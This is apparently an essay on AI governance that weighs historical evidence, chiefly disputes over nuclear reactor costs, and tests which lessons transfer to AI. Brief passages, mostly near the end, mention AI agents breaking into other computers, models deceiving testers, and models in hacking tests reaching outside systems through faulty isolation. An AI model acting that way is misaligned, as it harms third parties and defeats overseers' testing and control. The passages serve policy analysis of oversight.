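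Only one government has set out these aims in writing, and other countries have not agreed to them. The aims do not yet define which models or activities the compact would limit, or the penalty for violating it. Members would benefit from the institute's help with testing, which Burnham has offered to other countries. But the institute warns that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), so its standards may be better at exposing careless developers than at proving a powerful model safe.

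Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. That looks difficult, since Trump and Xi were far apart on wider rules in Shenzhen, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). G20 declarations also require consensus and are not legally binding.

Britain could make progress without unanimity by copying an approach from aviation. A group of countries with large markets could rate how well each developer's home government supervises it, and keep new models from poorly rated countries out of hospitals, banks and public services. American and Chinese companies that want those customers would then have a reason to ask their own governments for better oversight. These restrictions would not cover military systems or models that a company uses only internally,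 so the American and Chinese governments would still have to agree on inspections for those.

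## Judging whether governance made the difference and whether a case carries over to AI

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than President Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be part of the reason, but nobody can observe how many countries would have built bombs without it. Anyone who judges an institution's effect has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the institution, and anyone who copies the institution for AI is relying on that estimate.

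### Three ways to estimate the missing history

An evaluator can compare countries that had a rule with countries that did not. But countries also differ in wages, demand and industry, and the evaluator may mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the rule. Comparing countries with the same rule is a useful check. France and Spain, for example, planted very different amounts of genetically modified maize under one European law, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. Countries also affect one another. If a country without the rule buys machines that its neighbour's rule made more expensive, it pays part of the rule's cost, which the comparison then understates.

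Comparing one country before and after a rule avoids some of these problems, but other things may already have been changing. If accidents were falling by 5 percent a year before the rule, they will be about 23 percent lower after five years even if the rule does nothing. Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad year, so even an ordinary year afterward looks like progress.

The two comparisons work better together. Suppose accidents fall by 40 percent in a country with a new rule and by 20 percent in a similar country without one. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule reduced accidents by a quarter, because 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Economists used British drug research as this kind of comparison to estimate the harm done by the American drug law of 1962. The method's weak point is the assumption of a shared trend, which nobody can check directly.

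Evaluators can also trace decisions through minutes, letters and budgets, as historians did to connect the light-water reactor with the Navy. This can show how an institution influenced a technology, which statistics seldom can. But people record reasons that make them look good. A utility that cancels a reactor would rather blame the regulator than its own forecasts. Even an honest record of someone's reasons does not show what they would have done under different rules.

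### Did regulation make American nuclear power expensive?

Researchers have used all three methods to argue about the cost of American reactors. The dispute matters for AI because opponents of AI regulation often describe nuclear power as a technology that regulators ruined.

The cost of building American nuclear plants rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after the Three Mile Island accident, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). Both figures are in 2010 dollars and are "overnight" costs, meaning they exclude interest.

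Pielke argues that policy choices caused the increase, and considers rule changes during construction the best-documented cause. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many applied to plants already under construction, and workers sometimes had to tear out finished parts and rebuild them. Plants under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

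The figure of 2.8 probably overstates the effect of the accident, partly because costs were already rising. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in 2022 that costs had nearly tripled among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. If costs had kept rising by 10 percent a year, and the later plants came five years after the earlier ones, the trend alone would have multiplied costs by 1.6, leaving a factor of about 1.7 for the accident and its consequences.

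Dividing plants by when they were finished also puts the slow ones in the later group. Suppose two utilities start identical plants in 1972. The well-run project finishes in 1978 and the badly run one in 1984. Only the slow, expensive plant counts as "after the accident", so the later group would cost more even if the accident had changed nothing.

However, an increase before the accident doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because regulators were adding rules throughout the 1970s. To separate the effect of the rules from other causes, researchers looked for countries where the rules had changed less.

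### Costs also rose in France

France built 58 pressurised water reactors, a kind of light-water reactor, between 1971 and 1999. The state-owned utility EDF ordered them in large batches of the same design. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, told engineers to save their ideas for the next batch because "right now, we change nothing". If changing rules and varied designs fully explained rising reactor costs, French costs should have stayed fairly flat. But Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, described the programme as a case of "negative learning", in which costs rise with experience.

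France had not published the cost of each reactor, so Grubler estimated it. He explained his method in an earlier, longer version of the paper, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009). A French government report gave total construction spending for each year, and international records showed when work on each reactor began and ended. Grubler assumed that spending on a reactor rose to a peak and then fell, and used this to spread each year's total over the capacity under construction. His best estimate rises from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to about 14,500 for the last four reactors, at 1998 prices. Costs rose at least threefold under each of 24 sets of assumptions.

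Grubler thinks safety improvements had little to do with this. He blames the move to larger reactors, the replacement of American technology with French technology, and above all the new design of the last four reactors. Weak demand also mattered. In 1973 planners expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430. EDF had ordered too many reactors, so it spread construction of the last few over more years, partly to keep skilled people employed. The last four took an average of 126 months to build, twice as long as the first six.

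Dividing the roughly elevenfold American cost increase by the French increase of about 3.5-fold does not show that American rules tripled costs. Grubler's French figures include interest, and the American ones do not. The American figure also ends with the most expensive plants, while the French one ends with an average. American events also affected France, where the official reasons for the last design included lessons from Three Mile Island.

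The French figures are disputed. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* uses later data from the Cour des Comptes, France's public audit office, and concludes that earlier studies overestimated the cost increase. It also finds that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type, which supports Boiteux's policy.

France therefore shows that reactor costs can rise considerably under steady regulation, though unstable regulation may still have done harm in the United States. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which French regulators had truly acted independently of the institutions promoting nuclear power.

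### Seven countries and a fierce reply

Yip, Lovering and Nordhaus, in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power*, objected that the main earlier studies covered only the United States and France, with 26 percent of the world's completed reactors. In 2016 the three published overnight costs for 349 reactors, 58 percent of all those built, adding Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises the results. The United States was an outlier, several countries had much milder increases, and South Korean costs fell. The team concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. (Two of the three worked at the institute, which campaigns for cheaper nuclear power.)

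South Korea's first reactor was imported and cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. By 1997 the country was starting to build reactors that would cost about $1,700 per kilowatt, although a later, larger design cost somewhat more. One utility designed, built and owned the plants, and repeated a standard design.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, told serious students of nuclear costs to look elsewhere. Grubler was partly defending his own work, but several of the objections are good. They wrote that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the country's own nuclear utility without an independent audit. The French data left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Some of the early American decline came from demonstration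 reactors with a small fraction of a modern plant's capacity. They also noted that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident.

Their main complaint was that overnight costs ignore interest. Suppose a utility spends $5 billion on construction, evenly over the building period.

| Building time | Interest rate | Interest by completion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 percent | about $1 billion |
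| 10 years | 7 percent | about $2.1 billion |
| 10 years | 14 percent | about $5.3 billion |

The overnight cost is $5 billion in every row. The critics are right that a buyer needs to know the full amount. But the overnight cost is better for measuring how much extra labour and material a rule required, because it excludes the effect of interest rates. It also excludes the interest that builds up when a rule delays a plant, so it understates what regulation cost.

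Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused different questions, such as whether actual costs rise over time and whether projects exceed their estimates. They have also put their data online, which answers another complaint from the critics.

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that China halved its nuclear construction costs over two decades and then kept them stable. The paper credits stable regulation, domestic suppliers and standard designs. Since China had all three at once, we can't tell from its record how much each one contributed. Low wages help too. The Cato Institute notes that reactors in South Korea and China still cost two to three times as much to build as coal plants there, so some of the two countries' apparent advantage comes from cheap construction in general.

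### Where the American money went

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time total US nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common reactor designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. Repeating a reactor design was evidently not enough to lower costs, perhaps because the rest of the plant still varied from site to site.

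The team then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. New rules certainly created work for engineers and supervisors, but the 72 percent can't be attributed to regulation alone, because indirect costs also include payroll taxes and the cost of moving managers to the site, and poor planning can increase all of these.

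The researchers also modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work, another 30 percent or so to research and design changes, and the remaining 40 percent to declining performance on site. These shares depend on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change. Some redesigns, for example, may have been partly for safety, so regulation could account for more than 30 percent. Direct spending on the containment was also only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so these shares are not a reliable guide to the whole plant.

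Bad management was evident at nuclear construction sites, where skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. In a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of the unproductive time. The amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in American construction generally.

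### What the evidence allows

| Possible cause | Evidence that it mattered | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Changing safety rules | Workers had to redo finished parts of American plants | French costs rose under steady regulation |
| Weak demand for electricity | EDF stretched out its last projects after ordering too many reactors | Delay alone would not raise costs this much |
| Interest rates | Interest can exceed the cost of construction | Overnight costs leave out interest, and they rose too |
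| Project management | St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, while other American plants of the period cost over three times as much | A good manager may also cope better with new rules |
| Too little standardisation | South Korea repeated one design and its costs fell | American costs rose even within the same reactor design |

Regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive, especially when the rules changed during construction. But it was one of several large causes, and the evidence does not show precisely how much of the increase was due to regulation.

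One reason is that the causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose changing rules raise a plant's cost by half, and bad management raises it by half again. The plant then costs 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times what it would have cost without either problem. Removing either cause would cut the cost by a third, and removing both would cut it by 56 percent. So a critic of regulators and a critic of utilities could both be right that fixing the problem they blame would save a third.

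An expensive rule may also be worth its cost. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned cables that served several backup safety systems. The NRC responded with fire standards that the industry has called excessive ever since. Judging whether the industry is right would require an estimate of the damage the standards prevented, and the cost studies do not include one.

### What AI researchers have borrowed

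Similar uncertainty surrounds most historical cases that people apply to AI. In a 2024 study for RAND, a research organisation, Vermeer compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He looked at whether each technology was dangerous, had both civilian and military uses, was hard to develop, and involved something physical that governments could control. Nuclear technology met all four conditions. Encryption was dangerous and had military uses, but it was easy to develop and spread as software, so American export controls eventually failed.

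Vermeer uses several analogies rather than choosing a single best one, because AI systems vary so much. He suggests that dangerous AI could follow the nuclear or genetic engineering model, and that AI posing little danger could follow the Internet's model, in which private groups agree on standards. Sorting systems this way is sensible, because a frontier model that needs a huge data centre and a small model trained on virus DNA probably need different rules.

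Vermeer's study leaves out biological weapons and therefore treats genetic engineering as having no military use, which makes that case look simpler than it was. It also reflects the AI of 2024, when Vermeer thought that catastrophic risks from AI lacked the detail of nuclear ones. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made at least some of the dangers more concrete. Vermeer is cautious about drawing lessons from history, and quotes a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

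Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. They cover the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful and that the differences can themselves be instructive. For example, if a policy worked for nuclear weapons because inspectors could count plutonium, negotiators would know not to propose the same policy for AI, since inspectors cannot count software in the same way.

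Nuclear history can also supply concepts, such as deterrence, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Some of the works use it as a warning. One, by Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that an AI developer should not postpone safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals would learn its main ideas and leave it little time for that work.

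Hatz is right that people can learn from the differences between cases, but only if they know why the original policy worked. Otherwise they can't tell which differences matter. Making bold proposals easier to discuss is useful in politics, but it isn't evidence that they would work. Hatz's review includes only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so it can't show how many researchers studied that history and found nothing to borrow.

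The critics are more convincing when they argue that people often choose the analogy that suits the policy they already want. Someone who favours strict control might compare AI to plutonium, while someone who favours openness might compare it to the Internet. A useful test is to work through a second case that supports the opposite policy and explain which facts about AI make the first case a better guide.

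### A procedure for borrowing a lesson

Someone who wants to apply a historical lesson to AI should first name the mechanism, the steps by which the governance arrangement had its effect. "The IAEA worked" is too vague to copy. It is more useful to say that inspectors could compare the plutonium on site with the records and that someone had to explain any shortfall, because a reader can then check whether the same steps would work for AI.

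The next step is to list the conditions the mechanism needed to work. The best evidence that a condition was needed is a similar case where it was missing and the arrangement failed. Anyone applying the lesson to AI then checks whether each condition holds for the particular kind of AI in question. If one is missing, they can look for a substitute, keep only part of the lesson, or abandon it.

Six conditions come up often.

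| Condition | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visible physical inputs | Large data centres are hard to hide, but a copied model is easy to hide |
| Few producers | True for the most capable models, though the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Slow product cycles | False, since developers release several models a year |
| Measurable failure | Partly true, because people can count break-ins but cannot reliably measure deception |
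| Shared interest in safety | Partly true, because a disaster would hurt every developer, but they compete for customers |
| Agreement about the risk | Partly true, because governments say that humans must keep control, but experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is |

### Three lessons put to the test

The dispute over reactor costs suggests that regulators should avoid changing safety rules for a nuclear plant that is already under construction. When the rules change, workers have to tear out finished parts, the plant opens later and interest builds up. This lesson depends on a slow product cycle and on large physical works that are expensive to alter.

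AI models do not meet those conditions. A regulator that changes its testing rules can apply them to the next model, which may be only months away. Developers can also add monitoring or restrict access without retraining a model. AI regulators can therefore revise their rules much more often than nuclear regulators, which illustrates Hatz's point that we can learn from the differences between cases. The original lesson still applies to data centres, so a government that wants physical security or special monitoring equipment in them should say so before construction starts.

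Confidential reporting of near misses is a promising lesson from aviation. Pilots' reports to NASA can prevent accidents only if the crew recognises a near miss and the aircraft or procedure stays in use long enough for others to benefit from the warning. It also helps that airlines have little to gain from hiding a hazard from one another.

An AI engineer can recognise that an agent has entered someone else's computer, but may never notice that a model has deceived a tester. Warnings about a particular model also go out of date quickly. If analysts take six months to publish a warning about a model that stays in use for eight, the warning helps for only two months. Lessons stay useful for longer when they concern how companies test models and what they let agents do, because the same mistakes can happen with the next model. An AI scheme should concentrate on those lessons and send out warnings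 within days.

Having few producers makes anonymous reporting harder, though it makes most kinds of oversight easier. NASA can protect a pilot by removing names from a report because there are so many pilots. There are only half a dozen frontier AI developers, so readers might guess the company from the technical details alone. An AI reporting scheme would therefore need legal protection for the people who report, as well as anonymity.

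The biotechnology lesson comes from the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments and the graded precautions that scientists agreed on at Asilomar. Vermeer attributes the pause's success to a small community with shared norms, a narrow technical question and broad agreement that the risks were real. Human embryo editing makes a good comparison because it lacked several of these conditions. It involved more people, larger commercial interests and ethical questions that experiments could not settle, and scientists disagreed about whether to have a moratorium.

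Frontier AI has few producers, as recombinant DNA research did, but its commercial stakes are far larger and its developers disagree more about the danger. A voluntary pause is therefore unlikely to hold as well as the one in 1974 did. AI developers could more easily adopt the practice of matching precautions to the danger, because each can do so without its rivals' agreement. A developer could run its most capable models on isolated computers at first, and relax the restrictions as evidence comes in.

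Developers can also test whether a computer is really isolated, much as biologists tested their weakened bacteria. If someone had checked for an open internet connection before each of Anthropic's hacking tests, the company would probably have learned about the faulty setup before its models reached other organisations' systems.
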